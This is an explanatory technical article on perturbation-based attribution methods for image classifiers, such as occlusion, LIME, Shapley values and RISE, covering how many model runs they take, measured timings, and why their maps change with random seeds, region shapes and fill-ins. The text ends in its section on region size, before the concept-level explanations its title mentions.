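# Why perturbation-based explanations of image classifiers are costly and unreliable, and what concept-level explanations offer instead

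## What is a perturbation-based explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier takes an image and gives each of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar", a score or a probability. Most classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on labelled photographs. Much of the research on explaining classifiers uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An engineer can inspect every parameter of such a network and still not know why it classified a photograph as "Pomeranian". The reason can matter in practice, because a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on may fail on a cow on a beach.

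A perturbation-based explanation uses experiments to find the reason for a classifier's output. An analyst hides or alters parts of the image, runs the classifier again on each altered version and compares the outputs. Running the classifier once on one image is called a model run, or "forward pass". The result is usually an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to one output. Such maps typically appear as heat maps, with red for parts that raise the output and blue for parts that lower it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than 150,000 numbers, so most methods hide groups of pixels together. These regions may be square patches or "superpixels", which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar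 colour.

### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) gave an early and influential example in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To test whether a network trained on ImageNet located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings, they moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The ball was still visible, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

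Their other two photographs show why it helps to watch the output directly. In a picture of a car, the strongest response in a late layer of the network came from the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of a dog with people, the strongest response came from the faces, but covering the dog lowered the probability of the correct class the most. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects within the scene.

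Perturbation-based explanations follow the logic of a controlled experiment, in which the experimenter changes one thing, keeps the rest the same, and attributes any difference in the result to that change. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this logic to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". They identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, some for images and some for other data, and showed that three choices define each method: how to remove part of the input, which output to watch, and how to combine the results. These choices are independent of one another, and Covert and colleagues mixed them to build more than 60 new methods.

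### Three choices and one notation

Let x be an image divided into d regions, D the set of all the regions, and S any subset of D. Then π(x,S) is the image with the regions in S kept and all the others replaced, and f(π(x,S)) is the classifier's output for that image. Keeping every region gives f(π(x,D)) = f(x), while f(π(x,∅)) is the output for an image made entirely of replacement material. Computing each of these values takes one model run.

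**Removing a region.** A standard classifier accepts only complete images, so a hidden region must be replaced with something, called the fill-in. Common choices are black, grey, the region's own average colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the original, or new content from a generative model. Some methods try many replacements and average the classifier's outputs. Covert and colleagues argue that blur does not fully remove a region, because a large soft shape such as a mountain is still visible after blurring. The choice of fill-in can also affect the classifier's output.

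For a single image, the output measured is usually the probability of one class, and choosing a different class gives a different map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show a photograph of several sheep for which a standard network also predicted "cow". Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Some researchers prefer the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one, because a probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. An analyst can also measure the classifier's error against the true label, which separates regions that help it classify correctly from regions that mislead it. Averaging that error over a dataset gives an explanation of the model's general behaviour.

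With d regions there are 2^d possible selections, which produce too many outputs for anyone to read. Each method therefore summarizes the outputs as one number per region or as one small set of important regions. The well-known methods differ mostly in how they do this.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has three regions: the left eye, the right eye and the grass. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one eye is visible and 0.1 otherwise, whether or not the grass is visible.

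### One region at a time: occlusion

Occlusion is the general name for Zeiler and Fergus's procedure. The analyst hides one region, records the drop in the output, restores the region and moves on to the next. The importance of region i is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(π(x, D∖{i})),

where D∖{i} means every region except i. In the sliding version, the square moves by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes, so neighbouring positions may overlap.

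The formula is easy to interpret, but it measures the effect of hiding each region only while all the others are visible. In the invented case, hiding either eye leaves the other visible, and the probability stays at 0.9. Occlusion therefore gives all three regions a score of zero, although the classifier depends entirely on the eyes.

### Random combinations: LIME

Hiding several regions at once can expose this kind of redundancy. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does so at random and then fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a method for any classifier and applied it to both text and images. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default procedure for images:

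1. Split the image into d superpixels.
2. Draw n random selections S₁ to Sₙ, keeping each superpixel with probability one half. Fill the hidden ones with their own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on each altered image and record f(π(x,Sₖ)).
4. Give each altered image a weight w(Sₖ), which is larger the more of the original it keeps.
5. Fit a linear model g(S) = b₀ + the sum of bᵢ over the regions i in S.

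The fit in the last step chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σₖ w(Sₖ) · [f(π(x,Sₖ)) − g(Sₖ)]² + λ Σᵢ bᵢ².

The first part penalises mismatches between the linear model and the classifier, and the second, with its small constant λ, discourages large coefficients. Each bᵢ is the importance of region i, and the software usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

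The weight is w(S) = exp(−(1 − √(|S|/d))² / 2ν²), where |S| is the number of regions kept and ν is 0.25 by default. An altered image that keeps half of its regions counts about half as much as the original, and one that keeps a quarter counts about 14% as much. The method is called "local" because the linear model should match the classifier best on images close to x.

In the invented case, a fit that weights all selections equally and sets λ to zero gives each eye 0.4 and the grass zero, which is a sensible ranking. But the fitted model predicts 1.1 for the whole image instead of the classifier's 0.9, because a straight-line model cannot represent the fact that one eye is enough.

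Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole image. LIME is still in use despite this limit. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies the same sequence of segmentation, random hiding and regression to scanned documents.

### All orders of revealing: Shapley values

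In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Applied to images, the participants are regions and the proceeds are the classifier's output. Start with an image that is all fill-in, reveal the regions one by one in some order, and credit each region with the change in output at the moment it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

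φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(π(x, S∪{i})) − f(π(x,S))].

The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i. Occlusion gives region i the credit it would receive if it always came last. In the invented case, whichever eye comes first receives the full 0.8 and the other receives nothing. Each eye comes before the other in half of the orders, so each receives 0.4 on average, and the grass receives zero.

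The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the output for the whole image and the output for pure fill-in. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy and combine it with two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that a region absent from the input receives no credit. Consistency requires that a region's value does not fall if the classifier changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. This result holds for a given division into regions and a given fill-in, and does not help in choosing either.

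Analysts estimate Shapley values from samples, since the number of orders is enormous. The direct way is to draw some orders at random and average the credits, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) explains. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, reuses the regression from LIME without the λ term and with a different weight:

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d,|S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

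where C(d,|S|) is the number of selections of that size. Where LIME favours nearly complete images, this weight favours nearly complete and nearly empty ones equally. It becomes infinite for the full image and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. That rules out the mismatch between 1.1 and 0.9 in the LIME example.

### Averages over random masks: RISE

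RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, dispenses with the regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average output over all the masked images in which that pixel is visible:

aᵢ = average of f(π(x,S)) over random selections S that contain i.

In practice, the method draws N masks and sums them, weighting each mask by the class probability of its masked image. Dividing the sum by N and by the probability that a mask shows a given pixel turns it into an average.

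Petsiuk and colleagues build their masks from a coarse grid rather than from superpixels. They switch each cell on or off at random, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The enlargement is smooth, so pixels near the edge of a cell are only partly dimmed. They avoid switching pixels on and off individually because tiny scattered changes can disturb a classifier's output, and because there would be far more possible masks.

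If each region is equally likely to be kept or hidden, RISE gives each eye in the invented case a score of 0.9 and the grass 0.7. The 0.7 is the average output over all masks, so only the differences between scores in a RISE map are informative. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that when LIME weights all altered images equally, its coefficient for a region approaches twice the gap between the average output with that region visible and the overall average. For each eye, that is 2 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 0.4. If RISE and LIME used the same regions, fill-in and keeping probability, they would rank the regions identically in this limit.

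### Masks found by optimisation

Another group of methods searches for one especially informative mask instead of averaging over many. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two versions of the search. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest part of the image whose removal makes the class score collapse. It chooses a set of regions T to hide so as to minimise

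f(π(x, D∖T)) + λ|T|,

where λ sets the price of hiding more. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part that is enough on its own, and chooses S to maximise f(π(x,S)) − λ|S|.

The two versions can give different results. In the invented case, with a small λ, deletion returns both eyes because the probability falls only when both are gone, while preservation returns one eye because one is enough. Both results are correct, so a reader of the map needs to know which version produced it.

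Testing every set is infeasible, so Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and improve it step by step with gradient descent. An unrestricted search tends to find intricate patterns that disrupt the classifier's output without covering the object. In one of their examples, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. They therefore penalize irregular masks, build the mask at low resolution, and shift it slightly at random during the search. They usually fill in the masked areas with blur.

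The resulting formula balances the class score, the size of the mask and its smoothness, which are not measured on a common scale. Different balances give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the mask's area instead of balancing these terms. For each area a, such as 5% or 20% of the image, they searched for the smooth mask m of that area that gives the highest f(π(x,m)), where π(x,m) is the image with only the part under the mask kept. They then reported the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen threshold, usually the score of the unaltered image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image.

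### Infinitely small changes: gradient saliency

All of these methods make changes that a person could see. Gradient saliency uses the opposite extreme. For each pixel j it takes the derivative gⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the standard linear approximation of a function near a point:

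f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σⱼ gⱼ · (x′ⱼ − xⱼ).

Their map shows the absolute value of gⱼ, using the largest of the three values for a colour pixel. A single backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, computes the derivatives for all pixels at once.

Fading a pixel towards black, instead of covering it, shows how the gradient is related to occlusion. Fading it completely is occlusion with a black fill-in. As the fraction faded shrinks to zero, the drop in output divided by that fraction approaches xⱼ · gⱼ, the pixel's value times its gradient. Fong and Vedaldi derive this quantity by differentiating the output with respect to the mask. Simonyan and colleagues' map leaves out the factor xⱼ because it measures the effect of the same tiny change in every pixel, whatever its brightness. Ancona and colleagues show that the drop from full occlusion exactly equals xⱼ times the average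 gradient between black and the pixel's actual value.

Changing inputs slightly can rank their importance differently from removing them completely. Ancona and colleagues use a model of future capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But if the investor put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, removing the first reduces future capital by 1,050, while removing the second reduces it by only 500. Both rankings are right because the gradients measure the effect of investing one more unit, while removal measures the effect of the money already invested.

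Researchers often discuss gradient saliency alongside removal methods, since both produce attribution maps and relate changes in the input to changes in the output. But they usually classify it separately because it does not remove any part of the image, so the framework of Covert and colleagues, which deals with sets of removed features, does not cover it. It also requires a different kind of access to the classifier.

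### Outputs or internals

Occlusion, LIME, sampled Shapley values and RISE only require submitting images and reading the outputs. They therefore work on neural networks of any design, on other kinds of classifier, and on commercial services whose parameters are secret. Abhishek and Kamath (2022) note in their review, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, that gradient methods assume the analyst has the parameters and can run the backward pass.

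Optimised masks fall between methods that need only a model's outputs and methods that need its internals. Fong and Vedaldi describe their method as applicable to any black box, and its objective depends only on the model's outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues count it among the methods that need the model's internals, because the search follows gradients. Their classification is more accurate about who can run the method, since users need access to those gradients.

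### Cost and reliability

Critics of removal methods make two separate complaints. First, the methods take a lot of computation, because every altered image requires a model run and a single explanation may need a great many. Second, the explanations may be unreliable, because the map could change under another reasonable choice of regions or fill-in, or might not reflect what the classifier uses in the unaltered photograph.

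Some of the unreliability comes from using too few random masks, which makes the map noisy. Running the classifier on more masks steadies the map but takes more computation. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of altered images grows. Those values still depend on the superpixels and the fill-in, so an analyst with unlimited computing power could get a stable map and still not know whether to believe it.

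## How many runs of the model does one explanation take?

One attribution map for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a standard input size for networks trained on ImageNet, can take about 200 model runs or more than 40,000, depending on the method, the size of the regions and the precision the analyst wants.

### Counting the runs

Runs are easiest to count for occlusion, because each position of the square takes one. On a 224 × 224 image, a square k pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time has (224 − k)/s + 1 positions across and the same number down. A 16-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 14 positions in each direction, or 14² = 196 runs. A step of 8 pixels gives 27² = 729 runs, and a step of one pixel gives 209² = 43,681. One more run, on the unaltered image, gives the score that the others are compared with. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared occlusion with RISE, they used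 a 64-pixel square and a step of 8, which works out to 441 runs.

Occlusion with a moderate step takes hundreds of runs because it does not test combinations of regions. Exact Shapley values need a run for every possible selection of regions, and 196 patches have 2^196 selections, or about 10^59. At a billion runs a second, a computer would need about 3 × 10^42 years. Larger patches do not help enough, since even a 7 by 7 grid has 2^49 selections, about 560 trillion. Exact values become practical only at around 20 regions, which have about a million selections.

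Sampling methods let the analyst choose the number of runs. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered images, the default in its code. For RISE, they used 4,000 masks with VGG16 and 8,000 with ResNet50, two standard ImageNet classifiers, and chose both numbers by trial. They made the masks from a grid of only 49 cells, so RISE used more than 160 runs per cell on ResNet50.

Newer methods can take just as many runs. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy search that ranks image regions one at a time. It tests each region alone and keeps the best one, then tests each remaining region together with those already kept, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 tests. The searches Gu and colleagues measured took about 4,080 runs per photograph, roughly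 two per test. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of runs.

### Why extra runs help slowly

Sampling replaces an average over all possible masks with an average over N random ones. If the outputs for the masked images have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of their average is σ/√N. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

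In the invented photograph of a dog, the true RISE scores of an eye and the grass differ by 0.2. With 100 random masks, the measured gap has a typical error of about 0.11, more than half the true gap, and roughly one map in 30 would rank the grass above a given eye. With 400 masks, the error falls to about 0.05 and that mistake almost disappears. An analyst with only three regions would try all eight combinations instead of sampling masks, but real photographs have dozens of regions, with much smaller gaps between their scores. Separating two regions whose scores differ by 0.02 as reliably as 100 masks separate the eye from the grass would take about 10,000 masks.

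*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly RISE maps settle. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, it compared a reference map made with 10,000 runs with maps made from fewer runs. The rank correlation with the reference, which would be 1 if both maps put the regions in the same order, was 0.65 after 1,000 runs and only 0.73 after 7,000. Even with close to the recommended number of masks, a RISE map can therefore rank many regions differently from a map made with a few thousand more.

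Kernel SHAP, the regression method for estimating Shapley values, can be noisy too. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025), Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues computed two independent maps for each image in ten datasets, with 500 runs per map and 49 patches per image. They listed the ten highest-ranked patches in each map and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. The average was 0.211, which corresponds to three or four shared patches out of ten. Two random lists would share about two. Increasing one of the maps to 1,000 runs raised the average only to 0.233, partly because the other map was still noisy.

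Averaging over many photographs can hide this noise. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran their RISE experiment on ResNet50 three times, the average result on one test of map quality varied by only about 0.5%. But they acknowledged that some individual maps were noisy, especially when objects in the photograph differed in size.

### Smaller regions and larger images

A grid of 7 by 7 cells cannot show which part of a dog's eye mattered, because each cell is 32 pixels wide. Finer maps take more runs. If the occluding squares don't overlap, halving their width from 16 pixels to 8 raises the number of runs from 196 to 784. Doubling the width and height of the image while keeping 16-pixel squares has the same effect, and each run then also takes at least four times as much computation in most networks.

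Sampling methods have no fixed number of runs per region, but they also need more runs as regions get smaller. Hiding a smaller region usually changes the output less, while the random variation from the other regions remains. If dividing a region into four gives each part a quarter of the effect, measuring that effect with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many runs. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports this pattern in RISE. Grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side quickly produced stable but coarse maps, while grids with more than 12 produced noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000.

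### Measured times

The time an explanation takes depends on the classifier, the processor and the software as well as the number of runs. Three studies timed several methods side by side. Fel and colleagues used ResNet50 on a Tesla P100 graphics processor, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) used it on a newer Quadro RTX 8000. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) benchmarked 13 methods and averaged their times over eight network architectures and 1,000 photographs. The table gives the seconds per map. It includes Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations and gradients in a late layer of the network and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

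| Method | Fel and colleagues, 2021 | Novello and colleagues, 2022 | Nishankar and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | – | – | 11.0 |
| LIME | – | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | – | 4.1 | – |
| RISE | 13.2 | 8.4 | 0.67 |
| Optimised masks of fixed area | 26.5 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.015 | – | 0.027 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.031 | 0.36 | 0.032 |

Times can be reliably compared only within a column, because the research groups used different processors and settings. RISE took almost 900 times as long as Grad-CAM in the 2021 column and about 25 times as long in the 2026 column. Occlusion was the slowest method in the 2026 benchmark, although a coarse occlusion map needs far fewer runs than RISE. Running time can depend more on the step size, and on whether the software submits altered images singly or in batches, than on the choice of method. Nishankar and colleagues concluded that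 the slower methods offered little practical gain for the extra time.

### From one photograph to a dataset

A few seconds per map add up when an analyst wants to examine a classifier's behaviour in general. The standard ImageNet validation set contains 50,000 photographs, and explaining all of them with 8,000 RISE masks each takes 400 million runs. This would take more than seven days on Fel and colleagues' processor, which completed about 600 runs a second. At RISE's average speed in the 2026 benchmark, 50,000 maps would take about nine hours.

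The analyst would then have 50,000 maps. Looking at each for ten seconds would take about 139 hours. Averaging them would not summarize the classifier's behaviour, because the same object appears in different places in different photographs. The average would mostly reflect where photographers tend to put their subjects.

### Sampling more efficiently

Better sampling can produce a usable map from fewer runs. Fel and colleagues used Sobol indices, a statistical tool for finding which inputs cause a model's output to vary. Suppose that every region varies at random between hidden and visible, and let Var(f) be the resulting variance of the output. The total Sobol index of region i is

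Tᵢ = E[Varᵢ(f)] / Var(f),

where Varᵢ(f) is the variance that remains when only region i varies, and E is the average over all settings of the other regions. In the invented photograph, each eye has a total index of 2/3 and the grass has zero. The two eyes add up to more than 1 because the index gives each of them full credit for the effect they have together.

To estimate the indices, the method draws N pairs of masks. For each pair and each region, it replaces that region's setting in the first mask with the setting from the second and measures how much the output changes. Estimating every index takes N(d + 2) runs, where d is the number of regions. Fel and colleagues used 121 regions and N = 32, which makes 3,936 runs. They also spaced the masks evenly over the possible settings instead of drawing them independently, and allowed masks to partly dim a region. With 7 by 7 masks, their maps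 from 7,000 runs had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a 10,000-run reference.

They compared the maps by deletion score, which tracks the class probability as the tester removes pixels in order of claimed importance. A lower score is better. On a version of ResNet50, the Sobol maps scored 0.121 with 3,936 runs, while RISE scored 0.127 with 8,000. With only 492 runs, the Sobol maps scored 0.151, which was worse than RISE but much better than the 0.235 from removing pixels in random order.

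The Sobol method needs fewer runs, but a Sobol index is a share of variance and has no sign, so a region that lowers the class score can look as important as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues added a sign by occluding each region once, but the deletion score then worsened to 0.145.

Novello and colleagues reduced the number of runs further with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Their method compares every pair of random masks. If masks that both show or both hide region i tend to produce similar outputs, region i receives a high score. If the output does not depend on the region, the true score is zero. The comparisons take extra arithmetic but no extra model runs, and each mask provides information about every region. The error still falls only with the square root of the number of runs, but HSIC needs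 p runs to reach the same order of error that Sobol indices reach with p(d + 2).

With 764 runs on a 7 by 7 grid, HSIC took 0.96 seconds per map, compared with 8.4 seconds for RISE. Its deletion score on ResNet50 was slightly better, at 0.106 against 0.114. RISE had the better insertion score, at 0.554 against 0.470. The insertion score tracks the class probability as the tester adds pixels to a baseline image in order of claimed importance, and higher is better. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp maps like HSIC's do better on deletion, while more diffuse maps like RISE's do better on insertion.

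HSIC scores have no sign either, but the same runs can reveal pairs of regions that matter together. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2.

PhaseWin, a shortcut for greedy search, needed between 1,750 and 1,870 runs per photograph on the classifier ResNet-101 in Gu and colleagues' tests, less than half as many as the full search needed. On photographs that the network classified correctly, its insertion score was 0.804, compared with 0.841 for the full search. Gu and colleagues also propose looking only for the best set of k regions, without ranking the rest. The number of runs for that search does not have to grow with the number of regions, but the user must choose k in advance.

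### Training a network to predict the map

A more radical way to save runs is to train a neural network to predict the whole attribution map in one pass. Researchers call this network an amortised explainer because most of the computation happens during training and is spread over all the images explained later. FastSHAP is a well-known example for Shapley values. ViT Shapley applies the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them together.

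Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025), in *FW-Shapley*, extended FastSHAP to weighted Shapley values, which let the analyst give more weight to small or to large selections of regions. The training does not require correct maps to copy. At each step, the explainer predicts a value φᵢ for every region of a training image, and the procedure draws a random selection S and computes

[f(π(x,S)) − f(π(x,∅)) − Σ φᵢ over the regions in S]².

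It then adjusts the explainer to reduce this error. Over many images and selections, the predictions move towards the weighted Shapley values.

Once trained, the explainer is fast. On SVHN, a dataset of small photographs of house numbers, FastSHAP and FW-Shapley each explained 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds, while Grad-CAM took 17.9 seconds and gradient saliency 10.6. But the user first has to train both the explainer and a second network, a surrogate that imitates the classifier's outputs on partly hidden images. The maps describe the surrogate, so they can be wrong about the classifier where the surrogate imitates it poorly.

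Panda and colleagues proved that the average error of the predicted values is at most √(c(L − L*)), where c is a constant, L is the training error the explainer reached and L* is the error that exact values would give. Better training therefore leads to better maps on average. The bound is less useful for checking a particular map, because computing L* requires the exact values that the explainer is meant to avoid computing. An unusual photograph can also have a much larger error than the average.

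Yoshikawa and colleagues instead trained a classifier to output its own map. They made the training maps with Kernel SHAP, using 500 runs per image. For all of ImageNet, that comes to over 500 million runs, more than explaining the whole validation set with RISE. A user who would otherwise run Kernel SHAP at that setting would have to explain over a million images before the training saved any runs.

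To avoid repeating that computation, Yoshikawa and colleagues trained one copy of a network on ImageNet with the maps and another without them. They subtracted the second copy's parameters from the first's and added the difference to classifiers for ten other datasets. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 89.0% to 88.6%. The classifiers' maps agreed with the 500-run Kernel SHAP maps more closely than a second Kernel SHAP calculation did, even one with 1,000 runs (0.279 versus 0.233 on the top-ten comparison). The researchers suggest that training on many noisy maps averages out some of the noise.

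Yoshikawa and colleagues also repeated the training with shuffled maps, so that each photograph had another photograph's map. These classifiers still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation and 57% of the improvement in identifying the most important patch. Much of what the network learned was evidently a general pattern in the maps that had little to do with the individual photograph. A trained explainer could reproduce such a pattern even for an image where the classifier relied on something unusual, which is when an analyst most needs the explanation. The method also alters the classifier, so Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend methods such as Kernel SHAP when a user cannot change the model.

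### When the cost is small

For a single photograph, thousands of runs may not take long. In occlusion, LIME, RISE and HSIC, no mask depends on the result of another, so the analyst can prepare all the altered images in advance and submit them in batches. RISE's 8,000 images make 125 batches of 64, which several processors can share. A few hundred runs would take about a second on the processor that Fel and colleagues used. Batching helps less with optimised masks and greedy searches, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

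One set of runs can also explain many classes, because each run returns a score for every class. The runs used to make a RISE map for one ImageNet class can be reused for the other 999. Gradient saliency needs a separate backward pass for each class. At the speeds in the 2026 benchmark, making 1,000 gradient maps in sequence would take about half a minute, while the runs for all 1,000 RISE maps would take less than a second, plus some arithmetic to combine the masks.

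Methods that only run the model forwards also need less memory than methods that compute gradients, which have to store the network's intermediate results. Gu and colleagues measured the difference on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers questions about images. Their forward-only search for a small set of important regions took 15.8 seconds and used 7.2 gigabytes of memory. A gradient-based method took 11.3 seconds but used 27.1 gigabytes, or 16.0 after the researchers optimised it.

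These advantages shrink when the classifier is available only through a commercial service, which may limit the rate of requests or charge for each one. At ten requests a second, 8,000 runs take more than 13 minutes. Testing different settings takes more runs, because each new fill-in or division into regions requires its own set. An analyst who tried five fill-ins and four region sizes, with 8,000 masks for each combination, would need 160,000 runs to explain one photograph.

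## Why do the settings change the map?

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used four methods to explain why a standard network labelled an ImageNet photograph "matchstick". They ran each method three times, changing one setting between runs, and got twelve different maps. For LIME, they changed only the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random masks.

A map can change because the software drew different masks, used regions of a different size or shape, or used a different fill-in, or because the image is slightly different. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) notes that a user who sees LIME's explanation change cannot tell which part of the process caused it. The cause matters because each one needs a different remedy. More runs reduce the noise from random masks, but they cannot show which region size is right. A map that changes with the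 image may be correct if the classifier's calculation changed too. Recalibrating the classifier reduces the instability but does not remove it.

### Different random masks

Bansal and colleagues ran LIME with five seeds on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, dividing each into 50 superpixels. The maps for the same photograph differed clearly from seed to seed, and they also changed when the number of altered images increased from 500 to 1,000. *Green LIME* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to choose the altered inputs, describes this instability as the most common criticism of LIME. Fixing the seed makes the software return the same map every time, but that map is one of many the method could have produced.

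The amount of noise depends heavily on how the image is divided into regions. Quickshift and SLIC are two common algorithms for dividing it into superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured the noise on invoices, budgets and forms, using a ResNet50 classifier of scanned documents. The researchers explained each page repeatedly with new random masks and averaged the rank correlation between the resulting maps.

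| Regions | Rank correlation between repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |
| Text boxes, with a 30 by 10 grid for the rest of the page | 0.615 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 |
| Text boxes, with a 4 by 4 grid for the rest of the page | 0.843 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 |

As with RISE, divisions with many regions needed far more altered images before the maps became consistent.

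The 4 by 4 grid produced the most repeatable map, but it was less accurate than the map made with text boxes, with an insertion score of 0.589 compared with 0.764. Each grid cell covers a sixteenth of the page, so a highly repeatable map can still fail to show which line of text mattered.

### Different regions

Changing the regions changes the experiment. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

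Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of the occluding square's size on an image of a tennis ball on a black background, where the right answer is obvious. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew as the square grew from 5 to 53 pixels, until it was much larger than the ball. A 53-pixel square can overlap a ball that small from positions spanning an area 71 pixels wide. With a ball 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps. Even the 29-pixel square covers only about 15% of that ball, which was not enough to change the score much. An analyst who does not yet know which object matters cannot match the square to its size.

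Changing the size of the squares by one pixel can measurably affect the map. Maps made with squares of 52, 53 and 54 pixels looked almost identical, but on the two standard classifiers their error in locating the main object varied by about 10% of the average error.

Optimised masks also have settings, which in Fong and Vedaldi's method include the width of the blur and the number of search steps (300 by default). A wider blur made the maps sparser and noisier for a standard ResNet50, but smoother and more compact for one trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to its input. An analyst comparing the two classifiers could therefore reach different conclusions at different blur widths.

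Bansal and colleagues also found that changing the number of superpixels moved LIME's average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed. For optimised masks, the number of steps had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the width of the blur about 17 times. These ratios exaggerate the difference for a single photograph, because averaging over 1,735 photographs cancels most of the random errors but not a systematic effect of the region size.

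The shape of the regions can determine whether an analyst discovers a flaw in the classifier. Many of the scanned documents carry identification codes that differ by class, and earlier researchers found that classifiers lose much of their accuracy when the codes are covered. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* examined 60 pages. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. The comparison favours text boxes because it includes only pages where LIME ranked the code first using them, but an analyst who used only superpixels would probably have missed the problem on those 10 pages.

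### One eye or two

The invented photograph of a dog, with eyes A and B, shows why region size matters so much. The original classifier can identify the dog from either eye, but a second one gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 only if both eyes are visible, and 0.1 otherwise.

| | Either eye suffices | Both eyes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from hiding one eye | 0 | 0.8 |
| Drop from hiding both eyes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
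| Shapley value of each eye | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RISE score of each eye | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| RISE score of an irrelevant region | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the classifier needs to see only one eye, a square that covers one eye produces a blank map, while a square large enough to cover both produces a strong response. Both maps are correct, because they measure the effects of different changes. Comparing them also shows how the classifier uses the eyes, since its score would drop by 0.8 with either square if it needed both eyes.

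Shapley values don't show the difference between the classifiers. When the classifier needs both eyes, the eye that appears last gets the whole 0.8 instead of the one that appears first, but each eye still averages 0.4.

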